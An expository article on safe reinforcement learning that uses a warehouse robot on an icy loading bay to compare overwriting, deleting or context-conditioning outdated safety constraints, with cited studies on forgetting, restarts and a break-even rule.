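# Keeping old safety constraints tied to the contexts where they apply, instead of overwriting them

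## Constraints, contexts and three ways to treat an outdated constraint

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a program, by trial and error. The agent takes actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Safe reinforcement learning also limits what the agent may do in the process. Tomashevskiy (2026) points out in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* that most methods assume the designer knows these limits in advance and that they stay valid. Outside the laboratory, a limit can lose its purpose for a few months and then regain it. Unless someone decides how to treat the limit in the meantime, its treatment will depend on the defaults of the training procedure.

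A delivery robot, for example, might carry parcels between a warehouse and its loading bay. In December, water on the bay floor freezes. The robot skids into a rack several times, each time while moving faster than 0.5 m/s, and learns to stay below that speed there. By April the ice has gone and 2 m/s would be safe, but the robot still keeps to the old limit, which now only wastes time. It will need that limit again when the floor freezes next December.

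### Reward, cost and budget

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Given a state (the robot's position, speed and load), it yields an action (a speed command) or a probability for each available action. *Reward* measures success at the job, for example one point per parcel delivered, minus a small penalty for each second of travel. *Cost* measures harm, and designers keep it separate from reward so that extra parcels cannot offset extra collisions. The robot's cost function, which assigns a number to each state and action, could be 1 for every time step in the bay above 0.5 m/s and 0 otherwise. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) uses a cost of this shape for a simulated running robot, which incurs 1 whenever it exceeds 3.2096 m/s. The *budget* is the most cost the agent may accumulate. A *constraint*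 is a limit on what the agent may do, usually a cap on expected cost and sometimes an outright ban on certain actions in certain states.

The standard way to put these pieces together is the constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. A plain Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost and a budget:

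$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, $c$ is the cost and $d$ is the budget. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for the average over possible runs under the policy. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average total reward among those whose average total cost stays within $d$. If there are several kinds of harm, each gets its own cost function and budget.

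A common way to find such a policy is to train the agent on the combined score $r - \lambda c$, where $\lambda$ is never negative. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ when the measured cost exceeds the budget and lowers it when the cost is below the budget. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret $\lambda$ as the price of violating the constraint.

### Limits on the average, limits at every step, and shields

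A cap on average cost can make it best for a robot to break a limit on some trips. Suppose the robot can cross the icy bay fast, which takes three time steps above the limit and so has a cost of 3, or slowly, at no cost. Suppose also that the budget is 1 per crossing (ignoring the discount). Always crossing fast would exceed the budget, but a robot that crosses fast on a random third of its trips has an expected cost of exactly 1. It also delivers more parcels than one that always crosses slowly, so by the definition above it has the better policy. This is consistent with Altman's theory, in which the best policy in a constrained process may have to be random. Such a policy may be acceptable if the harm is tyre wear, but it is hard to accept if the harm is a robot sliding into a person on one trip in three.

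A per-step limit closes this gap. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) sets a threshold on the mean cost of each decision and measures violation by adding up only the excesses, so a low-cost step cannot offset a high-cost one. With a threshold of 0.5, steps that cost 0.9 and 0.1 have an acceptable average of 0.5, but the first still counts as a violation of 0.4.

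*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common formulations, ranging from a cap on expected total cost to a limit that must hold at every step with certainty. Intermediate forms include a cap on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state during a run, and a cap on total cost that must hold in every run, not just on average. An average limit can also be turned into a per-step one. The method in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) tracks the unspent budget and, in the simplest version, spreads it evenly over the remaining steps. With 6 units left and 12 steps to go, no step may cost more than 0.5.

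Per-step limits are hard to enforce through learning alone, because the agent learns partly by making mistakes. Engineers therefore often add a separate component, such as a *shield*, which checks proposed actions and blocks or replaces those that would break a constraint. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put a shield. It can come before the agent and provide a list of safe actions to choose from, or come after the agent and correct the chosen action only if it is unsafe. In either position, it should restrict the agent only as much as safety requires.

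A shield also has to account for future violations. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car driving towards a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) calls a state safe if it breaks no constraint now, and feasible if the policy will not go on to break one later.

The loading bay shows how much this difference can matter. Assume a friction coefficient of 0.1 on ice and 0.6 on dry concrete. From 2 m/s, the robot needs about 2 metres to stop on ice and about 34 centimetres on dry concrete. From 0.5 m/s on ice, it needs about 13 centimetres. A robot that enters the icy bay at 2 m/s with a rack one metre ahead cannot brake in time, so the shield must act before the robot reaches the doorway. The shield therefore needs a model of how the robot brakes. Alshiekh and colleagues require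 that model to be conservative, meaning that it must allow for everything the real surroundings can do. A shield computed for dry concrete fails this requirement on ice.

### Letting the constraint depend on a context

Neither the cap on average cost nor the per-step limit accounts for the ice melting in spring. Wachi and colleagues include a limit whose threshold can vary between time steps, as when the speed limit changes during a drive, but that threshold depends on the step count, which doesn't determine when there is ice. The robot needs a *context*, a condition that stays fixed for a while and determines which constraints hold, such as ice on a floor or a permission in force.

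*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) provides the basic model. The motivating application is websites, where the context is the visitor's age or device. Each context selects its own Markov decision process, and all of these processes share the same states and actions. The model keeps the context out of the state because the context never changes within a run. In the literature, CMDP can stand for either a contextual or a constrained Markov decision process.

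In later work on safety, the cost function can also depend on the context. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with driving, where denser traffic or more aggressive drivers can change both the consequences and the risk of a manoeuvre, while the possible states and manoeuvres stay the same. In the loading bay, ice changes the *dynamics*, since the same braking command produces a longer slide. It also changes the *cost function*, since 1 m/s is harmful in December but not in April. The *budget* may change too, for instance if the warehouse allows fewer over-limit steps in weeks when people unload by hand.

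Coursey and colleagues put all of this into one definition, the non-stationary constrained Markov decision process:

$$\big(\mathcal{S},\ \mathcal{A},\ \{p^{(\tau)}\},\ \{r^{(\tau)}\},\ \{\mathcal{C}^{(\tau)}\},\ \{d^{(\tau)}\}\big)$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions. The superscript $\tau$ numbers the tasks, which is their word for sets of environmental conditions and corresponds to contexts here. For each task, $p^{(\tau)}$ gives the probabilities of the next state, $r^{(\tau)}$ the reward, $\mathcal{C}^{(\tau)}$ the list of cost functions, and $d^{(\tau)}$ the list of budgets, one for each cost. While the agent is in task $\tau$, it should solve the following problem:

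$$\max_\pi V_\pi^{(\tau)}(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \begin{cases} V_\pi^{(\kappa)}(s)\ \ge\ V_{\pi^*_\kappa}^{(\kappa)}(s)-\epsilon & \text{for every earlier task } \kappa\\[4pt] V_\pi^{\mathcal{C}_j,(\kappa)}(s)\ \le\ d_j^{(\kappa)} & \text{for every earlier task } \kappa \text{ and for } \tau \text{ itself}\end{cases}$$

$V_\pi^{(\tau)}(s)$ is the expected total reward, with later steps discounted, that policy $\pi$ collects in task $\tau$ from state $s$. The first condition requires the present policy to earn nearly as much in every earlier task $\kappa$ as $\pi^*_\kappa$, the best policy the agent found while it was in that task. The designer sets $\epsilon$, the largest shortfall allowed. The second condition is for safety and requires $V_\pi^{\mathcal{C}_j,(\kappa)}(s)$, the expected total of the $j$-th cost in task $\kappa$, to stay within that task's budget $d_j^{(\kappa)}$.

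In the robot example, $\tau$ is April and $\kappa$ is the winter before it. Under the definition, the robot must deliver as many parcels as it can on the dry floor, using a policy that would still respect the winter budget if the robot were immediately put back on ice. The tolerance $\epsilon$ applies only to reward, so the robot may become slightly slower at winter deliveries but may not exceed the winter safety budget.

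The policy in this definition takes only the state as input. If the state does not show whether the floor is icy, the robot has to drive the same way in both seasons, and it can respect a tight winter budget only by driving very slowly in April too. In the paper on adaptive constraints, Tomashevskiy gives the policy a second input, an estimate of the current context, so the robot can drive differently on ice and on concrete.

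Coursey and colleagues narrow the problem by assuming that changes are abrupt, that the agent knows when one happens, and that constraints are soft, so that a violation counts against the agent but is not strictly forbidden. These assumptions do not entirely match the loading bay. In their two running benchmarks, the simulated robots lose and regain legs, which changes the dynamics, while the constraint, a speed limit, stays the same. The definition also covers cases where the limit itself lapses, a possibility that *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025) had already raised for some systems.

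### Overwriting, deleting or keeping the limit

In April the robot, or its operator, can do one of three things with the winter limit.

| Treatment | Rule in store after April | First icy morning next December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overwrite | In the bay, stay below 2 m/s | A limit exists, with the wrong number |
| Delete | None for speed in the bay | No limit |
| Keep with a condition | In the bay, when icy, stay below 0.5 m/s | The old limit applies, provided the robot detects the ice |

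*Overwriting* means changing a learned constraint so that its earlier form can no longer be recovered. An engineer who edits a number in a settings file but archives the old file has not overwritten it. A robot that has overwritten its limit still has a speed cap for the bay next winter, but the cap suits dry concrete. A shield that only enforces this cap will allow a command of 1.8 m/s on ice. The robot would have to skid again to relearn the 0.5 m/s limit.

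This change can happen without anyone ordering it. Suppose the robot trains with the penalty weight $\lambda$ described above, and the cost signal consists of the skids themselves. The dry floor produces no skids, so the measured cost drops below the budget and the algorithm lowers $\lambda$ step by step. Over the spring, the penalty that held the robot back in winter fades.

Deletion removes the cost function and its budget from the problem. The robot's driving doesn't change immediately, because its policy is still the one that winter training produced. It speeds up only as it learns, through further training, that fast crossings earn more reward. If training stops in April, the robot may keep driving slowly through the following winter, even though no constraint requires it. If training continues, by December the constraint and the slow driving are both gone, along with any record that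 speed in the bay was ever a problem.

The remaining option is to store the limit together with the contexts in which it applies, as a *context-conditioned constraint*. The cost function becomes 1 when the floor is icy and the robot is driving faster than 0.5 m/s in the bay, and 0 otherwise, so the constraint has no effect on a dry floor. Next December the robot will still have the speed limit, the place and the condition, but it will have to tell ice from dry concrete. If it mistakes ice for a dry floor, it won't enforce a constraint that applies, which is called a *missed constraint*. The opposite error produces a *needless constraint*, where the robot drives slowly on a dry floor when it doesn't need to.

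### Catastrophic forgetting

A limit that a neural network has learned may have no text to edit, because it exists only in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of earlier learning when such a network trains on something new. Researchers have studied it since McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) explains that training on a new task changes weights that were important for an earlier one. If the robot's network trains all spring on dry-floor data, the training may alter the weights that made the robot slow down on ice. Mixing data from both seasons would prevent this, but in spring the only icy data are whatever the robot has saved. Coursey and colleagues found that one safe-learning method broke an unchanged constraint more often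 just after a change of task. However, poor performance does not prove that the old learning is gone. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on new facts. Its recall of certain old facts collapsed, partly recovered without any further training on them, and then slowly eroded. During the collapse, the old facts were still in the weights, but the model could not retrieve them. These results concern facts in language models, and a driving policy may behave differently. If it behaves the same way, a robot that speeds across the ice next December may still have its winter limit stored in its weights but be unable to use it.

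## Deciding whether to keep, narrow, rewrite or delete a constraint

If a warehouse robot's speed limit, meant to prevent skids on ice, only wastes time in April, the right fix depends on what is wrong with the limit. The ice may come back next winter. The robot may have learned a stricter limit than even ice requires. The skids that led to the limit may never have happened, or the warehouse may have removed whatever made the floor freeze. The robot's experience on a dry day is the same in all these cases, so the operator has to find the reason before changing the limit.

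### Four explanations and the evidence for each

| Explanation | Example in the loading bay | Treatment | Evidence for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The hazard belongs to a context that can return | The floor freezes in most winters | Keep the limit and narrow it to icy floors | Every recorded skid happened on ice, and the bay can still freeze |
| The hazard is real but the limit has the wrong value | 0.8 m/s would be slow enough on ice | Rewrite the number | Trials on ice at speeds around the limit |
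| The hazard never existed | A faulty wheel sensor logged skids that did not happen | Delete the limit | Camera footage contradicts the sensor |
| The hazard has gone for good | The warehouse has installed floor heating | Retire the limit | A known physical change removes the cause |

*Retiring* a constraint means withdrawing it because its hazard no longer exists, and this requires its own procedure. Rewriting a constraint doesn't change its purpose. Tomashevskiy separates stable safety goals, such as avoiding collisions, from the specific limits that serve them, which may have to change with conditions.

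Rewriting a limit requires evidence from the context where it applies. Suppose the robot's slowest skid on ice happened at 0.9 m/s, and the fastest it has crossed ice without trouble is 0.5 m/s. The right limit for ice is then probably between those speeds, and finding it requires more driving on ice.

An absence of incidents is a poor guide to whether a constraint is still needed, because the constraint itself can prevent them. A robot that obeys the limit makes no fast crossings, so its log contains no fast skids, whatever the state of the floor. If the limit is lifted in April and the robot makes 300 crossings at 2 m/s without a skid, a common statistical rule of thumb puts the skid rate below 1% (three divided by the number of trials, at 95% confidence). But this applies only to dry floors, where all four explanations predict safe crossings. The 300 crossings therefore justify driving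 fast in April but provide almost no evidence about what to do with the limit next winter.

A quiet period is evidence that a hazard has gone if the hazard had a chance to appear. Suppose the bay normally freezes in four winters out of five, independently from year to year. Three ice-free winters in a row have a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%, if nothing has changed, and 1 if the cause of the ice has gone permanently. They therefore multiply the odds that the cause has gone by 125. An operator who started with odds of 1 to 10 would end with odds of 12.5 to 1, which favours retiring the limit.

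The operator does not have to wait that long. The logs of the original skids may record the temperature, the load and the state of the wheels. Staff can also freeze a small patch of floor in an empty area and send the robot across it. Both checks examine the conditions in which the limit was supposed to matter.

### What overwriting does to a learned constraint

Coursey and colleagues tested how safely agents behave when they keep training as conditions change. They compared eight learning methods on three simulated benchmarks, with five random seeds (separate training runs) per method. Two benchmarks use the running robots that lose and regain legs: HalfCheetah, which has one front and one back leg, and the four-legged Ant. The robots' condition changes every million time steps. In the third benchmark, Safe Continual World, a robot arm learns to close a faucet, push a button and close a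 drawer, then repeats the sequence, training for 2 million steps on each task. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal. The benchmark measures the safety violation at each step as the mug's tilt in degrees, so a mug lying on its side scores 90.

One of the methods, constrained policy optimization (CPO), comes from safe reinforcement learning. It limits the size of each policy update and chooses updates that should keep the expected cost within budget, but it has no mechanism for remembering earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does have one. After each task it estimates how important each network weight was, and during later training it penalises changes to the important ones:

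$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_B(\theta)+\sum_i \frac{k}{2}\,F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

$\mathcal{L}_B$ is the loss on the current task $B$, which training is meant to reduce. $\theta_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, $\theta^*_{A,i}$ is its value at the end of the earlier task $A$, $F_i$ is its estimated importance, and $k$ sets the strength of the protection.

EWC contains no safety term, so Coursey and colleagues built two variants that do. *Safe EWC* subtracts five times the cost from the reward at every step. *Cost-Fisher EWC* (CF-EWC) keeps the reward unchanged but divides each sample's contribution to the importance estimate by one plus its cost. A moment with the mug on its side then counts 1/91 as much as a moment with the mug upright. This is meant to protect the weights behind safe behaviour and leave those behind unsafe behaviour free to change.

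The table gives average total cost and normalised forgetting, which is the drop in performance between the end of one visit to a task and the start of the next, as a share of what the agent had gained by training. Performance is measured by reward for the running robots and by task success for the arm.

| Method | HalfCheetah: cost / forgetting | Ant: cost / forgetting | Arm: cost / forgetting | Arm: success rate |
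| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPO | 496 / 0.59 | 886 / 0.30 | 68,818 / 0.56 | 85% |
| Safe EWC | 393 / 0.18 | 312 / 0.05 | 25,014 / 0.07 | 14% |
| CF-EWC | 6,294 / 0.22 | 11,209 / 0.01 | 126,259 / 0.51 | 79% |
| EWC without a safety term | 6,423 / 0.24 | 11,062 / 0.01 | 130,253 / 0.37 | 88% |

Safe EWC forgot less than CPO on all three benchmarks. Its cost was clearly lower only on the Ant, where both methods had standard deviations below 90. On HalfCheetah, the standard deviation of its cost (452) exceeded the mean, and on the arm, the spread was very large for both methods.

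Safe EWC's low cost on the arm came with a low success rate. It completed 14% of the tasks, compared with 85% for CPO, and an arm that seldom reaches the button has fewer chances to knock over the mug. Its low forgetting score also means less here, because an agent that rarely succeeds has little performance to lose. Another safe-learning method, CPPO-PID, had the lowest cost of all (18,057) and a success rate of 1%.

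CPO's violations jumped after a change of task. It tipped the mug more when the arm first switched from the faucet to the button, and again when the button task returned. Coursey and colleagues interpret this as forgetting the constraint. The first jump is weak evidence for that, because CPO had never trained on reaching past a mug for a button and may not have learned the movement yet. The second jump is better evidence, because by then CPO had trained on the button task for 2 million steps. Safe EWC showed no comparable jumps.

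CF-EWC failed as a safety method. Its safety cost was only 2% lower than that of EWC without a safety term on HalfCheetah, and slightly higher on the Ant. CF-EWC makes unsafe weights easier to change but does not push them in a safe direction, and here the reward favoured running faster. An agent meant to keep a constraint needs the cost function, or something else that still penalises violations.

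How the penalty enters training also matters. When the researchers moved Safe EWC's penalty from the reward into the loss, cost on HalfCheetah rose from 393 to 6,423. They suggest that the penalty was too weak compared with the other terms. However, the reported reward, forgetting and cost are identical to the last digit to those of EWC without a safety term, which suggests that the penalty had no effect. This would happen if the program added the recorded cost to the loss as a fixed number, which changes the value of the loss but not how training updates the weights.

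*On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods*, an earlier study by three of the same researchers, reports forgetting separately for each condition. Each time the HalfCheetah got its missing leg back, CPO had lost an average of 47% of its earlier reward, while Safe EWC had lost 20%. By the fourth visit to the intact condition, Safe EWC also broke the speed limit less often than CPO.

### Forgetting a constraint that is temporarily unnecessary

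The constraint stayed valid throughout both studies, so the results cover the forgetting of a constraint that still applied. They do not measure the value of keeping an outdated one, and testing that would require a sequence in which a limit applies, lapses and applies again. Safe EWC also received a penalty for every violation in every task, whereas in the loading bay the penalties stop in spring. No comparison used this penalty without EWC, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of memory from that of continued penalties.

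*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) describes a test closer to the loading bay. An agent first learns to cross a frozen lake, drawn as a 4 × 4 grid, without falling into holes. It then trains on a second lake with holes in different places. The squares that had holes in the first lake are safe in the second, so the agent has no reason to keep avoiding them during this training. Finally, the researchers put the agent back on the first lake.

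After ordinary retraining, only 10% of runs on the old lake were safe, averaged over ten seeds. With EWC the figure was 60%, and with SafeAdapt it was 100%. All three methods earned the full reward on the new lake, so forgetting gave the agent no advantage in this small example. On an 8 × 8 lake, SafeAdapt did somewhat worse on the new task.

SafeAdapt starts from a list of the dangerous squares and the safe moves at each. It computes a range for every network weight such that the agent's preferred move on every listed square is safe as long as all weights stay within their ranges. After each training step, it clips any weight that is out of range. The agent's input includes a marker for which lake it is on, so it can in principle treat the same square differently on each. The guarantee requires a finite set of states and actions, so a robot with continuous speeds would have to approximate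 them with a finite set.

After ordinary retraining, 90% of runs were unsafe, even though the agent still preferred a safe move on 88% of the old dangerous squares. One bad square on the usual route can make a whole run unsafe, so an operator who tests a constraint on a random sample of situations could miss the problem. But in a second environment, where the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones, all methods kept every run on the old task safe.

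### Three premises behind keeping a constraint

Keeping an outdated constraint is useful only if its context may return, the agent will recognise the return, and learning the constraint again would do harm.

Estimating the chance that a condition will return requires knowledge of the particular setting. The benchmarks cannot provide this estimate because their conditions recur by design. The intact HalfCheetah, for example, appears in four of eight stages. Weather records can help estimate whether ice will return, and the operator can look up whether a permission expires.

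*How often* contexts repeat also affects the benefit. *Equipping Experts/Bandits with Long-term Memory* (2019) deals with a learner that chooses repeatedly among fixed options while the best option changes. *Regret* is the reward it loses compared with a benchmark that switches between options at the right times. For the version in which the learner sees the results of all options, the bounds on regret with and without long-term memory are, up to a constant factor,

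$$\sqrt{T\Big(S\ln\frac{nT}{S}+n\ln\frac{K}{n}\Big)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{T\,(S\ln T+S\ln K)}$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds, $S$ the number of switches, $K$ the number of options and $n$ the number of different options the benchmark uses. With 10,000 rounds, 20 switches and 1,000 options, the bound without memory is about 1,800. If the benchmark only alternates between two options, memory lowers it to about 1,230. If it moves to a new option each time, so that $n=20$, the bound with memory is about 1,620, and most of the benefit is gone.

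Whether an agent forgets is a separate question from whether relearning does harm. *Recall or Relearn?* (2026) tested a model that makes predictions from a limited memory of recent examples and discards the oldest first. The model forgot severely. When an earlier pattern returned, its accuracy over the next five batches of data was only 17% to 51%, against at least 99% for a model supplied with stored examples of that pattern. But emptying the memory when the pattern changed allowed the model to recover within two batches, so stored examples would have spared it at most two batches of poor predictions.

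For a robot, the equivalent of those two batches is the number of accidents it has before it relearns the old limit. If it learns only from skids, it damages something each time it learns. If one gentle slide at low speed is enough, or if the robot can practise in a simulator with a good model of ice, the harm may be small. A high forgetting score doesn't show which case applies.

These experiments tested the premise about recognition least. Coursey and colleagues announced every task change, and the frozen-lake agent could read from its input which lake it was on. *Recall or Relearn?* suggests what can happen without such help. On eight data streams, stored examples beat an emptied memory by 3.09 percentage points when the stored segments matched the true patterns. When the boundaries were shifted so that segments mixed two patterns, the stored examples did 3.67 points worse than an emptied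 memory. Realigning the segments restored a gain of 3.01 points. Similarly, a limit filed under the wrong context could be worse than no limit. Detecting ice in the first place is a problem for context identification.

### Methods that forget on purpose

Much of the theory for changing environments favors forgetting old data because it can mislead, as *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) shows with simple examples. Suppose an option has paid 0 on each of 100 trials and then starts to pay 1 every time. A learner that averages all the trials needs 100 new ones before the average reaches one half. Mendelson and Tadmor call this effect *belief inertia*. Similarly, a robot that pools data from all its crossings of the bay will overestimate the risk in April because of the winter's skids, and underestimate it in December after months of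 dry crossings.

A *sliding window* reduces the inertia by using only the most recent data. *Non-stationary Bandits with Knapsacks* (2022) applies one to a problem with limits on resource use, where the learner estimates both reward and consumption from the last $w$ rounds. With a 60-day window, a delivery robot would have discarded all its data on winter skids by early summer.

A short window makes the learner rebuild its knowledge repeatedly even when nothing has changed, while a long one retains misleading data after a change. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that for one standard sliding-window method, no length avoids both problems. Even with at most one change, the method's worst-case regret over $T$ rounds grows at least as fast as $T^{2/3}$, up to a logarithmic factor, whereas another known method achieves roughly $T^{1/2}$. Over a million rounds, that is 10,000 against 1,000, ignoring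 constants and logarithms. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2020) shows another problem when actions affect later states: a naive window can mix data from different periods into a model in which some states seem far harder to reach than they ever were.

*Restarts* go further and periodically wipe the learner's estimates. In *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, Ding and Lavaei (2022) use restarts that reset the policy to choose every action with equal probability and set its value estimates to zero. Their method requires a *variation budget*, a bound known in advance on how much the rewards, constraints and dynamics change in total. It also requires either a bound on how much the constraint changes within each period or a guarantee that some policy always satisfies the constraint with room to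 spare. With that guarantee, and with finitely many states and actions, they prove that total violation over $M$ episodes grows no faster than $M^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, so the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero.

*Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar reason for restarting, which is that old samples become less useful as the system changes. Its main algorithm resets its estimates every $K^{0.6}/B^{2/3}$ episodes, where $K$ is the total number of episodes and $B$ is the variation budget. With 100,000 episodes and a budget of 8, it restarts every 250 episodes. Another version works when the budget is unknown, but its bound on regret is weaker.

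Wei and colleagues prove zero cumulative violation once there are enough episodes, but for a toy problem with 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and a safety margin of 1, the theorem requires more than $10^{50}$ episodes. This is a worst-case condition and practical performance may be much better, but the guarantee doesn't cover a robot's first few winters.

Both guarantees also concern totals over the whole run. Under the definitions in Ding and Lavaei and in Wei and colleagues, an episode that more than satisfies the constraint can cancel a violation in another, so careful crossings in March can offset skids in December. A cap on average cost has the same weakness. The variation budget counts a return to an old condition as a full change, so going from ice to dry concrete and back to ice draws on the budget twice, even though the robot has seen ice before.

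*Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024) cites a 2009 result by Mannor and colleagues that if an adversary chooses both the losses and the constraints, no learner can guarantee that regret and constraint violation will both grow more slowly than time. Such a guarantee therefore needs some limit on how the world changes. Restart methods rely on the total amount of change being limited, while methods that store old constraints rely on familiar conditions returning.

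Deliberate forgetting is therefore sensible when conditions drift without repeating, when mistakes do little harm, or when the agent can't reliably tell which context it is in. Even then, erasing everything may discard useful knowledge. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) resets estimates only as far as the environment could have changed, and restarts when reward drops. These modifications cut regret by 74% and 91% in two test environments, neither of which had safety constraints. But an agent that only forgets has nothing to recall when an old condition returns, so *A Probabilistic Framework for Adapting to Changing and Recurring Concepts* (2024) treats recall as a separate task from gathering experience and forgetting what no longer applies.

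### Enforcing the strictest limit everywhere

The robot could also drive at 0.5 m/s all year, which would remove the need to recognise ice or store a condition. When contexts differ only slightly, one cautious policy may lose very little. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* reports that with milder changes, such as in mass or friction, a single policy could handle all the simulated tasks.

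Keeping the strict limit has a larger downside in the loading bay. If the bay is 10 metres long, a crossing takes 20 seconds at 0.5 m/s and 5 seconds at 2 m/s. At 100 crossings a day, the strict limit wastes 25 minutes of every dry day, or 6,250 minutes over 250 dry days. Slow driving may also make a job with a deadline impossible, and an agent under a heavy safety penalty may stop attempting the job, much as the arm with a 1% success rate seems to have done.

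### The break-even rule

Whether to keep a constraint or overwrite it depends on four quantities, all for the same period, such as one year. Let $q$ be the chance that the context returns, and $h$ the chance that the agent recognises it in time if it returns. Let $R$ be the harm of relearning the constraint, and $M$ the combined burden of maintaining the constraint and enforcing it when the hazard is absent.

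An agent that overwrites the constraint expects to lose $qR$. An agent that keeps it pays $M$ in any case, and still suffers $R$ if the context returns unrecognised, so it expects to lose $M+q(1-h)R$. Keeping is better when

$$M+q(1-h)R<qR,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q\,h\,R>M.$$

Suppose the robot would need ten skids to relearn its winter limit, and each skid leads to 30 minutes of repairs and tidying. Then $R=300$ minutes. False ice alarms add 9 minutes of slow driving a year and sensor upkeep takes 4, so $M=13$. If the robot recognises ice nine times out of ten, $h=0.9$. The break-even chance of return is $13/(0.9\times300)$, or about 4.8%. In a bay that freezes in four winters out of five, the expected loss is 37 minutes if the limit is kept and 240 minutes if it is overwritten.

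These inputs are illustrative, and the threshold can move a long way when they change:

| Change to the example | Keep if the chance of return exceeds |
| --- | --- |
| None | 4.8% |
| The robot recognises ice only three times in ten | 14% |
| More false alarms raise $M$ to 60 minutes | 22% |
| A single skid is enough to relearn the limit ($R=30$) | 48% |

The strictest-limit policy wastes 6,250 minutes, far more than the conditional limit's expected loss of 37, so the conditional limit is better when the harm is only tyre wear and dented racks. If people work in the bay, however, the harm from an unrecognised return of the ice might be equivalent to 100,000 minutes. The robot misses the ice in 8% of years ($0.8\times0.1$), so the conditional limit would then have an expected loss of about 8,000 minutes, more than driving slowly all year. The two policies are equal at a harm of about 78,000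 minutes, and better ice detection would raise that figure. Where no amount of saved time could justify the risk of injury, the comparison doesn't apply, and the limit has to stay in force unless the robot can rule out ice.

If the operator is unsure which of the four explanations is true, $q$ is the chance that the hazard was real multiplied by the chance that its context returns. Suppose the operator is 90% confident that the skids were false readings from a faulty sensor. The chance that the limit will matter next winter is then $0.1\times0.8$, or 8%, which is still above 4.8%. The rule therefore favours keeping the limit even though it is probably mistaken, because storing it is a small burden compared with ten skids.

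A direct test can quickly reverse that answer. Suppose that, if the hazard is real, a fast crossing on ice causes a skid half the time. The chance of making five fast crossings of a frozen test patch without a skid would then be only 1 in 32. Five such crossings would lower the probability that the hazard is real from 10% to about 0.35%, and the probability that the limit will matter next winter to about 0.3%. Although 300 crossings on a dry floor could not justify deleting the limit, the operator can delete it after these five on ice, because 0.3% is well below the threshold.

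## Defining the contexts

How the operator describes a context affects both how likely it is to return and how likely the robot is to recognise it. The robot's skids all happened in the loading bay, in December, during delivery jobs, on ice, and when no manager had cleared the bay for fast driving. The operator could store any of these facts as the condition for the 0.5 m/s limit, and each would switch the limit on at different times next winter.

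### What to tie the limit to

| Condition | The loading-bay limit | Who can observe it | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Place or time | In the bay, December to February, stay below 0.5 m/s | The robot, from its map and clock | Ice comes in March, or January is dry |
| Task label | On jobs marked "winter delivery", stay below 0.5 m/s | Whoever assigns the job | Someone forgets to change the label |
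| Physical dynamics | In the bay, when friction is below 0.3, stay below 0.5 m/s | The robot, by sensing or test braking | The reading is wrong or comes too late |
| Permission in force | In the bay, stay below 0.5 m/s unless the shift manager has cleared it for fast driving | The manager, and the robot through a record | The clearance is out of date |

The calendar is the easiest condition to check, but it only roughly matches when the hazard is present. Suppose the bay is icy on 45 of the 90 days from December to February and on 5 days in March. A limit tied to those three months slows the robot on 45 days without ice, which wastes 1,125 minutes at 25 minutes a day. It also leaves the robot with no limit on the 5 icy days in March.

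Friction fits much better, because low friction causes the skids. However, the robot can measure friction only by braking or turning on the floor, and by then it is already in the bay. A practical condition might combine a floor thermometer, which switches the limit on before the robot reaches the doorway, with a low-speed braking test inside the bay, which confirms the limit or lifts it.

A permission exists only in a record, so a floor sensor can't detect it. The manager can grant or withdraw it without changing anything in the bay, including how slippery the ice is. A clearance given on a dry afternoon is dangerous if it is still in force when the floor freezes overnight, so it needs an expiry time. Permissions matter most for language-model agents, whose limits often depend on what somebody has authorised.

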